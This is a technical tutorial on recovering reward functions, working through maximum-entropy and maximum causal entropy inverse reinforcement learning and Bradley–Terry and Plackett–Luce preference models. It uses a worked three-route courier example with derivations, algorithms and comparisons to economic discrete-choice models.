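# Recovering Reward Functions: Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning Compared with Preference Ranking

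## Rewards, demonstrations and rankings: the background

A reward function defines what counts as doing well by giving a number to each situation an agent can be in, or to each action it can take there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine and infers a reward function that would explain it. An algorithm can also learn a reward function from people's judgements, by fitting scores that predict which of two or more pieces of behaviour they will pick as better.

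Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) is a widely used method for learning rewards from demonstrations. It assumes that the probability of a course of behaviour rises exponentially with the reward it collects. Methods that learn rewards from rankings are called preference ranking. Both start from the same description of an agent making choices.

### One small decision problem

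In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define a Markov decision process (MDP) as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

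Take a courier who cycles every morning from a depot to a customer. Three routes lead there, each with two stretches of road.

| Route | First stretch (reward) | Second stretch (reward) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | steep hill (−1) | riverside path (+3) | 2 |
| B | quiet street (+1) | main road (0) | 1 |
| C | quiet street (+1) | steep hill (−1) | 0 |

The states are the depot, the six stretches and the customer's door. The courier chooses one of three turnings at the depot and after that can only ride on, so every transition is certain. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions on one ride. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance an 80% chance of taking route A from the depot and a 20% chance of taking route B. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. The depot and the door carry no reward, so the true returns of routes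 A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. These routes and returns will serve as the worked example for both methods.

Researchers usually describe each state by features, which are measured properties such as steepness, instead of learning a separate number for every state. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Here three features are enough: steep (weight −1), riverside (weight 3) and quiet (weight 1). Route C has one steep stretch and one quiet one, so its return is −1 + 1 = 0. A real problem needs more features. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and described each path by 22 counts, covering miles of each type of road and the number of turns of each kind.

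Discounting shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor the return becomes

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t),$$

so if the courier leaves the depot at $t = 0$, route A is worth $-\gamma + 3\gamma^2$ and route B is worth $\gamma$. Route A wins only when $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds. A more impatient courier would avoid the hill and take B, with exactly the same likes and dislikes. An observer who guesses the discount factor wrongly can therefore misread the reward. The worked example keeps $\gamma = 1$.

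### Reward, value and utility

Reward, value and utility are easy to confuse. The hill on route A has a reward of −1, the lowest of any state, but its value, the return the courier can expect from that state onward, is 2 because the riverside path comes next. An observer who sees the courier head for the hill every morning and concludes that the courier likes hills has mistaken the hill's value for its reward.

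Value also depends on the policy, which reward does not:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s, \pi\right].$$

The reward at the depot is 0 whatever the courier does. The depot's value is 2 for a courier who always takes A, 1.8 for one who takes A on four mornings out of five and B on the fifth, and 1 for one who picks a route at random.

Utility is the score that a ranking model assigns to a whole trajectory, here a ride, to predict which of two rides a person will call better. If people judge rides purely by their returns, then 2, 1 and 0 can serve as utilities for the three routes. But they may not judge that way. Somebody who hates to finish on a climb might rate route C below a ride over the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Both rides have one steep stretch and one quiet one, so rewards computed from those features add up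 to the same total for each, whatever the weights. To get from utilities back to rewards, a researcher has to assume that the utility is a sum of rewards along the trajectory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes this assumption for clips one or two seconds long. Short clips create another problem, because people may also consider what comes after the clip. Shown only the first stretch of A and of B, a person who adds up rewards will prefer the quiet street, but a person who thinks about where each road leads will prefer the hill.

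### The inverse problem

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities, and has to find the reward function that best explains a set of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated the problem for optimal behaviour and identified degeneracy as the central difficulty, since a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal.

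Suppose the courier takes route A every day. The true weights explain this. Weights of zero on everything also explain it, since all three routes then return 0 and any behaviour is optimal. Weights of 2 for steep, 1 for riverside and 0 for quiet explain it too. They describe a courier who loves hills, and give the routes returns of 3, 0 and 2. Observing the same behaviour on more mornings would not show which weights are right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Mathematics can answer fairly exactly how far the ambiguity extends and what extra data would reduce it.

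Real behaviour adds the opposite problem, because assuming optimality can rule out the true reward, as it does for a courier who usually takes A but sometimes takes B when only one is best. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an MDP in general has a single best action in each state. Strict optimality therefore leaves only rewards under which A and B tie exactly, including the all-zero reward. Any practical method needs an account of why people do not always do the best thing and a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

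### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

A machine meant to ride like the courier could learn a direct mapping from states to actions, without learning a reward. This is called imitation learning, and it often works. The reason to learn a reward instead is that it can still apply in circumstances different from those in which somebody observed the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi likewise point out that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies.

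Suppose the river floods, so that the hill on route A now leads onto the main road. A machine with a copied policy still goes up the hill, for a return of −1, while a machine with the true weights works out that B is now best. Rawat and Rust cite a similar result from Fu and colleagues (2018), who trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The policy from an imitation method failed completely, while an agent trained on a reward recovered by a form of IRL developed a new crawling gait.

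Alignment researchers want AI systems to pursue what people actually want, so the difficulty of writing rewards by hand gives them a further motive to learn rewards from people. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A designer can write a simple reward that roughly captures the task, but a system that optimises it will often score well without doing what the designer wanted. They connect this problem to wider concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems. A reward learned from people might avoid the mismatch, and researchers can examine it before a system acts on it.

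All of this depends on recovering the right reward, or one close enough. The weights that favour hills explained the courier's habits well, but after the flood they give A and C a score of 2 each and B a score of 0, which puts the best route last. Rawat and Rust warn more generally that rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment may imply different behaviour in another. Abbeel and Ng could ignore this problem because they had a more modest aim. Their algorithm finds a policy whose expected feature totals match the expert's. With a linear reward, two policies with the same feature totals earn the same return whatever the weights are, so the machine does as well as the expert even if it never learns what the expert wanted. This guarantee covers the environment in which the totals were matched.

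### What each kind of data costs and assumes

Demonstrations are easy to collect when people perform the task anyway. Ziebart and colleagues gathered GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, without asking the drivers about their preferences. A 2024 project on Google Maps used 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published application of IRL.

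Demonstrations are harder to give when the demonstrator has to do something unnatural. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, which a person may be unable to operate well but can still watch and judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) adds that inexperience makes good demonstrations hard to get. Physical effort matters too. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared two groups of 12 people on a standard workload questionnaire. Those who answered preference queries rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while those who corrected a robot by moving it by hand rated it at 31.7. The study found no evidence that the queries took more mental effort, but with groups this small it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

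How long a comparison takes depends on what the person has to look at. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per pair of clips, and whole experiments used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), where 25 people designed signals for a robot, a query interaction took 27 seconds on average. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration contains a choice at every step. Researchers often ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because they assume relative judgements are easier to give, an assumption that *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) traces to earlier work. Christiano and colleagues found that this held in some domains.

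Demonstrations and rankings differ more in their assumptions about people than in their costs. A demonstration is evidence about a reward only if that reward guided the behaviour. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) contrasts this with a person who compares the driving of two other agents, where the reward to be learned is the judge's, regardless of what the drivers wanted. A demonstrator also needs correct beliefs about the world and the skill to act on the reward. A courier who takes route B may dislike the river, or may not know about the path. Economists who estimate preferences from behaviour often deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

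A person who compares two complete rides needs neither the skill nor the beliefs that a demonstrator relies on, because both outcomes are visible. Comparisons can also pair any two trajectories, while a demonstration only gives information about alternatives from the same starting point. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) formalizes this difference as an advantage for comparisons. However, the judge has to pay attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) aims to recover the evaluation a person would give after processing everything relevant, and treats their actual answers as measurements of it filtered by limited attention. For example, a judge who notices the river in a clip but misses the hill will give a sincere answer that doesn't take the hill into account.

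### How the two lines of work developed

Learning from rankings has a longer history than learning from behaviour. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that turns pairwise choices into scores, so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that one item beats the other. Chess ratings work in a similar way. Work on behaviour followed in 1964, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which objective would make a given controller optimal. From the 1970s, economists developed their own methods for inferring preferences from choices.

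Russell brought the question into artificial intelligence in 1998, and Ng and Russell gave it its first algorithms two years later. They characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then used a heuristic to choose the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng shifted the emphasis to matching features. Ziebart and colleagues kept the matching but objected that many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature totals, and in 2008 they used the principle of maximum entropy to pick one. Their paper has a three-route example of its own, which tests whether a model gives equal probability to three paths that earn the same reward.

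Preference-based reinforcement learning developed from about 2011 in work by Akrour, Wilson, Fürnkranz and others. Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole trajectories in small problems, with features written by hand. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with neural networks and the whole trajectories with short clips, which let them apply the approach to Atari games and simulated robots. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* described preference learning as generally formulated as an IRL problem, and reported that a common method is to estimate the reward from demonstrations and then refine it with comparisons.

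Demonstrations and comparisons now also share a model of human error. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) treat both as Boltzmann-rational choices, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its value. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. The demonstrator chooses among all available actions at each step, while the judge chooses between two trajectories. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative when $\beta$ was high and comparisons were more informative when it was low, even with the same $\beta$ for both. When people are bad at the task, it may therefore be better to begin with comparisons, contrary to the common recipe of beginning with demonstrations.

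## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to trajectories

MaxEnt IRL keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learned behaviour match the demonstrator's average feature totals. Among the distributions over trajectories that meet this requirement, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, and that choice determines the reward weights.

### From feature totals to probabilities

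Write $\phi(\tau)$ for the feature total of a trajectory $\tau$, the sum of $\phi(s)$ over its states. Let $\bar\phi$ be the average total over all the rides observed. The task is to find a probability $p(\tau)$ for each trajectory such that

$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \bar\phi.$$

Suppose the observer records only steepness and counts an average of 0.755 steep stretches per ride. Route B, the only one without a hill, must then have probability 0.245, but A and C can share the other 0.755 in any proportion. Of the distributions that fit this count, the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes formulated in 1957, picks the one with the largest entropy $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$. An even split between A and C maximizes entropy, so each gets 0.378. Ziebart and colleagues argue that any other choice would express a preference between paths that the feature totals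 do not imply. Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention a second justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The maximum-entropy prediction minimizes the expected log loss when an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the data.

To solve the problem, attach a multiplier to each constraint: a vector $w$ for the feature totals and a number $\lambda$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. The quantity to maximise is

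$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) + w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau)-\bar\phi\Big)+\lambda\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)-1\Big).$$

Its derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ is $-\log p(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot\phi(\tau) + \lambda$. Setting this to zero gives

$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau')}.$$

The multipliers $w$ now act as reward weights, and $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ is the return. Trajectories with equal returns have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by $e$, about 2.72. This exponential form follows from maximizing entropy under the constraints, rather than from a separate assumption.

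The normalising sum $Z$, or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. It runs over every trajectory the agent could have taken, so rides the courier never chose also affect the estimate. With a fixed horizon, $Z$ is always finite. For open-ended trips it can be infinite even if every state has a cost. For example, if a junction has two loops leading back to it, each costing 0.5, there are $2^n$ ways to ride $n$ loops, each with weight $e^{-0.5n}$, so their combined weight grows by a factor of about 1.21 with every loop. Ziebart and colleagues point out that $Z$ cannot be infinite at the fitted reward weights when the demonstrations all end after finitely many steps.

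"No preference beyond the features" covers only the features the observer recorded. If the observer had recorded only steepness, the fitted steep weight would be $\log(0.378/0.245)$, or about +0.43, even though the courier's true weight is −1. The hill leads to the riverside path, and without a riverside feature, the fit attributes the courier's preference for that path to steepness.

### The likelihood gradient and the three routes

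There is another way to arrive at the same weights. Take the exponential distribution as a statistical model and choose the $w$ that makes the observed rides most probable. The average log-likelihood per ride is

$$\ell(w)=w\cdot\bar\phi-\log Z(w).$$

Differentiating $\log Z$ gives $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_\tau \phi(\tau)e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}$, which is the average feature total that the model predicts. So

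$$\nabla\ell(w)=\bar\phi-\mathbb{E}_w[\phi(\tau)],$$

observed minus expected feature counts. If the demonstrator passes more riverside stretches than the model predicts, the riverside weight goes up. The gradient is zero when the totals match, which was the original constraint. With a linear reward and certain transitions, $\ell$ has no lesser peaks for gradient ascent to get stuck on.

For the courier, the returns of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so $Z$ is 11.11 and the routes have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log of the ratio of two probabilities gives back the difference in return, because $Z$ cancels. Here $\log(0.665/0.245)$ and $\log(0.245/0.090)$ are both 1, which matches the true differences. Observed counts give only approximate values. If the courier took the routes on 67, 24 and 9 of 100 mornings, the two estimates would be 1.03 and 0.98.

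Now suppose the observer has the exact frequencies and starts from zero weights, where each route has probability one third.

| Feature | Observed average | Expected at zero weights | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| steep | 0.755 | 0.667 | +0.089 |
| riverside | 0.665 | 0.333 | +0.332 |
| quiet | 0.335 | 0.667 | −0.332 |

A step of size 1 makes the weights equal to the last column. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26. This improves the fit for A, but the steep weight moves in the wrong direction because the courier's favourite route includes a hill. At the new weights, the expected number of steep stretches is 0.763, against 0.755 observed, so the next step lowers the steep weight.

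The ascent ends at −1 for steep, +1 for riverside and −1 for quiet. The returns are then 0, −1 and −2, one unit apart as they should be. The steep weight is right, but the other two are each 2 below their true values. Every route has exactly one stretch that is either riverside or quiet, so adding 2 to both weights adds 2 to every return and changes no probability. This is one of the invariances of the reward, and it matters once the roads change. After the flood, A and B would have equal returns under the fitted weights, but B's return would be two units higher under the true weights.

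If a courier took A every morning, no finite weights would give A a probability of 1, so the likelihood would keep rising as the weights grew. The analyst therefore penalises large weights or stops the fitting early, and the size of the fitted reward then depends on the penalty or the stopping rule. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method that has an effect similar to a penalty on the weights' absolute values and also guards against errors in averages taken from few demonstrations.

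### The algorithm for a finite MDP

A town where a rider has three options at each of 20 junctions has about 3.5 billion routes. The algorithm avoids listing them by working state by state, and it repeats three steps until the weights settle.

1. **Go backward to get a policy.** Start from $V_T(s)=0$ at the end of the horizon and compute, for each earlier time,

$$Q_t(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

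$$V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}.$$

2. **Go forward to get visitation counts.** Start from the probability $D_0(s)$ of beginning in each state and compute

$$D_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

3. **Update the weights.** Add up the features of each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them (and by $\gamma^t$ if there is discounting), to get $\mathbb{E}_w[\phi]$. Then set $w\leftarrow w+\alpha(\bar\phi-\mathbb{E}_w[\phi])$ for some step size $\alpha$.

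The first step is soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum over $Q$ values in ordinary value iteration with a smooth approximation, the log of the sum of their exponentials. With the true weights, the riverside path has a soft value of 3 and the hill before it has −1 + 3 = 2. At the depot, the three turnings have $Q$ values of 2, 1 and 0, so the soft value is $\log 11.11$, or 2.41. Subtracting this from each $Q$ value and exponentiating gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The forward pass then assigns these numbers as the expected visits to each stretch of A, B and C, respectively.

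Each pass may have to combine every state, action and next state at every time step, which takes up to $|S|^2|A|$ operations per step, or $|S|^2|A|L$ for trajectories of length $L$. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) gives this figure for an algorithm that accepts demonstrations of different lengths. The running time of their first version grew with $L^2$ instead of $L$, and they removed the extra factor by padding short demonstrations with a dummy state. The padding made the program about 10 times faster on a 16-square grid and about 100 times faster on a larger one. The weight update takes little computation compared with the two passes.

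Sparse transitions greatly reduce the computation. The Pittsburgh road network has over 300,000 road segments but only 900,000 legal moves between them, so each pass processes 900,000 moves per time step instead of 90 billion pairs of segments. Fitting rewards to taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 segments, took Snoswell and colleagues about eight hours on a 24-core machine. When the horizon is infinite, the backward pass must repeat until the values stop changing, which Rawat and Rust note is very slow when the discount factor is close to 1. Because the computation depends on $|S|$, continuous states require either a grid of cells or a different method. Exponentiating a return of 800 overflows ordinary floating-point numbers, so Snoswell and colleagues advise subtracting the largest term before exponentiating and adding it back afterwards.

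The backward pass also makes whole routes compete for probability. Ziebart and colleagues compare this with an alternative model in which each choice depends on the ordinary value of the best continuation. In their example, three paths earn the same reward, but two of them share their first stretch. The alternative model splits the first choice evenly and gives the paths 50%, 25% and 25%. Under soft value iteration, the shared stretch has a soft value higher by $\log 2$ because it leads to two equally good options. This doubles the odds of choosing it, so each path gets one third. On held-out taxi trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely path matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the alternative, a small but statistically significant gain.

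A drawback of counting options is that the estimated reward depends on what the analyst counts as a distinct option. If a map listed the two sides of the riverside path as separate routes, the same weights would put 80% of rides by the river instead of 66.5%. An observer using that map would have to lower the path's estimated reward by 0.69 to fit the same courier's rides.

### Why chance needs causal entropy

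So far each action has had one certain result. For uncertain transitions, Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 to multiply in the transition probabilities:

$$p(\tau)\propto e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau)}\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

They offered this as an approximation, on the assumption that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. To see what goes wrong, suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1.1 or a gamble that pays 2 or 0 with equal odds. The gamble is worth 1 on average, so it is slightly the worse option. Under the 2008 formula its weight is the sum over its two outcomes, $\tfrac12e^2+\tfrac12e^0=4.19$. The sure reward has weight $e^{1.1}=3.00$. The formula therefore predicts the gamble with probability

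$$\frac{4.19}{4.19+3.00}\approx 0.58.$$

The agent seems to prefer the worse option because the formula has changed the odds. It gambles in 58% of cases, winning in 51% of all cases and losing in 7%, so a fair coin would have to come up heads in 88% of the gambles. Gleave and Toyer describe the flaw as letting the agent "pay" for a good outcome with the log of its probability, here $\log 2$, or about 0.69. In their example, a long path leads safely to a reward of 1, while a shortcut leads there half the time and otherwise to a reward of −100. If later rewards are discounted steeply enough, the 2008 formula favours the shortcut.

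The cause is the entropy of the whole trajectory, which has two parts:

$$H(\tau)=\sum_t H(A_t\mid S_t)+\sum_t H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t).$$

(There is a further term if the starting state is random, but the agent cannot affect it.) The first part measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are, and the second how unpredictable the world is. Maximising the total gives credit for actions with uncertain results. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, maximised only the first part, the causal entropy. It conditions each choice on what the agent knows at that moment and never on how later chance events turn out. Their solution is the backward pass given above, in which the average over next states is an ordinary one:

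$$\text{2008: } \log\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}\qquad\text{causal: } \sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

For the gamble, the 2008 expression is $\log 4.19=1.43$, while the causal one is 1. The causal model then predicts the gamble with probability

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{1.1}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.1}}\approx 0.475.$$

When transitions are certain the two expressions are equal, which is why the courier's routes never showed the difference.

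The mistake also distorts the estimated reward. Suppose an agent gambles 47.5% of the time, and an observer who knows the payoffs of 2 and 0 uses the 2008 formula to estimate the sure reward. The observer would get 1.53 instead of 1.1, because the formula builds in a preference for risk that the agent does not have.

Snoswell and colleagues defend the 2008 model by showing that, among distributions that match the feature totals, its formula gives the one closest to what the world's dynamics alone would produce. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The closest distribution can still give one side of a coin an 88% chance. They also found that the algorithm published in 2008 doesn't compute the formula's distribution exactly. Its backward pass uses the 2008 average, but its forward pass moves through the states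 with the true transition probabilities. In a world where every action leads to every state with equal probability, the forward pass gives equal visitation counts, while the formula favours rewarding states. Snoswell and colleagues take the formula as the standard and call the counts incorrect. But no policy can affect where the agent goes in such a world, so a real agent would produce equal counts.

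Making the two passes consistent can matter a lot in practice. On a slippery 16-square grid with 50 demonstrations, Snoswell and colleagues measured how much value an agent loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one. The loss was 55 with their exact algorithm and 634 with the 2008 one. This is evidence against mixing the two kinds of average, but not evidence for the 2008 formula over the causal one, which is also consistent.

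Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 that the causal version has the smallest worst-case log loss among models limited to information already revealed. They also tested it on five noisy attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. A controller that was optimal for the recovered costs did better on the true cost than the demonstrations had. A method that looked for costs under which the noisy flights were optimal did poorly because no such costs existed.

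When outcomes depend on chance, observed feature counts can reflect luck as well as preference. If a demonstrator gambles ten times and wins seven, no policy can be expected to match the resulting feature total, and the fitted reward will reflect some of that luck as if it were preference. The observer can avoid this by computing average features from the demonstrator's action frequencies and the known transition probabilities, instead of from the outcomes that happened to occur.

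### A neural network in place of the weights

A weighted sum cannot express a courier who enjoys the river only where the path is flat, unless somebody adds "flat and riverside" as a feature. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a state's features and outputs its reward. Most of the algorithm stays the same. By the chain rule, the gradient for the network's parameters $\theta$ is

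$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}=\sum_s\big(\mu_D(s)-\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial R_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrator visited state $s$ and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is the visitation count from the forward pass. The difference serves as an error signal for each state, and backpropagation carries it through the network.

In the courier example, when all rewards are zero, the error is +0.332 on both stretches of A, −0.089 on both stretches of B and −0.243 on both stretches of C. Adding the errors on the two steep stretches gives 0.332 − 0.243 = 0.089, which is the steep gradient from before. The original method is the special case of a network with a single linear output.

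Wulfmeier and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers on simulated grids, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. The networks matched the best existing methods on one benchmark and beat them on another, where the reward depended on combinations of features. With convolutional layers, which process a state's surroundings, they could learn from a raw grid without hand-made spatial features.

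Gleave and Toyer note that with a non-linear reward the method is still maximum likelihood but no longer has the feature-matching justification, although it seems to work well in practice. The likelihood may also have several peaks, and each update of the network still requires a full backward and forward pass through a known MDP. Later methods instead estimate the expected counts from sampled trajectories, which makes it possible to handle continuous states.

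### Temperature, and the economists' version

The derivation fixed one unit of return to multiply the odds by $e$. A temperature $\sigma$ makes that adjustable:

$$p(\tau)\propto e^{G(\tau)/\sigma}.$$

It is the inverse of the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann-rational model, so a higher temperature means more random choices. For the courier's returns of 2, 1 and 0 it has these effects:

| Temperature | Route A | Route B | Route C |
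|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Behaviour alone cannot separate $\sigma$ from the size of the reward, because only their ratio enters the formula. Analysts usually set $\sigma=1$, so the fitted rewards are in units of log-odds. If one courier's fitted weight is larger than another's, that courier may have a stronger preference or a smaller $\sigma$, meaning more consistent choices.

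Economists had reached nearly the same equations two decades earlier, in work on dynamic discrete choice. In John Rust's 1987 model, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the agent always takes the best action. Its choices look random to an observer because each action $a$ has the reward $R(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a shock known only to the agent. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with scale $\sigma$ and mean zero, the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$. The expected value of the best option is then the soft value, $\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$.

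Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, showed that the match extends to estimation. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm searches over reward parameters in an outer loop and solves the decision problem in an inner one. For a linear reward, its policy and likelihood gradient are identical to those of maximum causal entropy IRL. Rawat and Rust call the two models "nearly isomorphic". The match depends on how the shocks enter the reward and how they are distributed. The shocks must be independent from one moment to the next. A courier who avoids the river for a week because of a bad knee violates this condition.

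The two fields interpret the entropy differently. In IRL it represents a tendency to randomise, which Gleave and Toyer describe as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. In the economic model it equals the average benefit from the unseen shocks. When the agent chooses action $a$, the expected shock on that action is $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For the courier, this is 0.41 when choosing A, 1.41 when choosing B and 2.41 when choosing C. Adding the routes' returns of 2, 1 and 0 gives 2.41 for each. Route C looks bad to the observer, but on the few mornings when the courier picks it, the unseen shock makes it as good, on average, as A is when the courier picks A.

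How a machine should ride on the courier's behalf depends on which account is true. If the courier's departures from A are mistakes, the machine should always take A. If they are responses to the day's circumstances, always taking A earns 2 on average, while the courier's own choices earn 2.41. The route frequencies are the same under both accounts, so we can't use them to tell which is true. Neither account fits a courier who is still trying poor routes to learn about them.

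Economists have also developed ways to reduce the computation. Maximum causal entropy IRL solves the decision problem again for every gradient step. A method that Hotz and Miller published in 1993 first estimates the policy directly from how often people take each action in each state, then uses that estimate in place of the solved policy when computing future values. Rawat and Rust note that, for a linear reward, the computationally demanding equations need solving only once, at the start. This approach adds noise because the estimated policy is itself uncertain. Later versions reduce the noise by updating the policy with the fitted reward and repeating the process.

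### The recovered reward is not the soft value

Soft values include future entropy as well as future reward, and they are as easy to mistake for rewards as ordinary values are. At the depot, the reward is 0 but the soft value is 2.41, which is the sum of an expected return of 1.58 from the courier's mixture of routes and an entropy of 0.83.

A state can have a high soft value even with no reward ahead of it. A square with ten exits, all leading to worthless dead ends, has a soft value of $\log 10$, about 2.30. The hill on route A has a lower soft value, 2, even though it leads to the river.

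Rawat and Rust give an extreme case of confusing value with reward, in which the reward of each action is the log of its observed probability, $\hat R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This "reward" always fits the behaviour perfectly. For the courier, it assigns −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 to the three turnings at the depot and 0 to everything after them, since $\log 1=0$. The rewards for the first turn therefore include all the courier's preferences about hills, rivers and quiet streets. After the flood, these rewards don't change, so A still ranks first although it is now the worst route.

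## How utilities are fitted to rankings of behaviour

MaxEnt IRL compares each observed ride with every ride the courier could have taken, while preference ranking compares it only with the other rides that a judge saw. The judge might be a customer who watches recordings of routes A, B and C and picks the better one of each pair.

### From comparisons to utilities

The Bradley–Terry model gives each trajectory $\tau$ a utility $U(\tau)$. The probability that the judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is then

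$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{U(\tau_1)}}{e^{U(\tau_1)}+e^{U(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(\tau_1)-U(\tau_2))}}.$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the utility difference. If the judge's utilities are the true returns of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731 each, and A beats C with probability 0.881. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 2, so the log-odds for A over C are the sum of the other two. This makes the model testable. If a judge matched the first two rates but preferred A to C only 70% of the time, no set of utilities would fit all three.

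The Plackett–Luce model extends this to full rankings. The judge picks the best of all $K$ trajectories, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Writing $\tau_1$ for the top-ranked trajectory and $\tau_K$ for the last, the ranking has probability

$$P(\tau_1\succ\dots\succ\tau_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{U(\tau_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{U(\tau_j)}}.$$

The order A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and the reverse order has probability 0.024. The factor 0.665 is also the probability of the courier taking A under MaxEnt IRL, since both models exponentiate the returns of the same three routes. With only two trajectories, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

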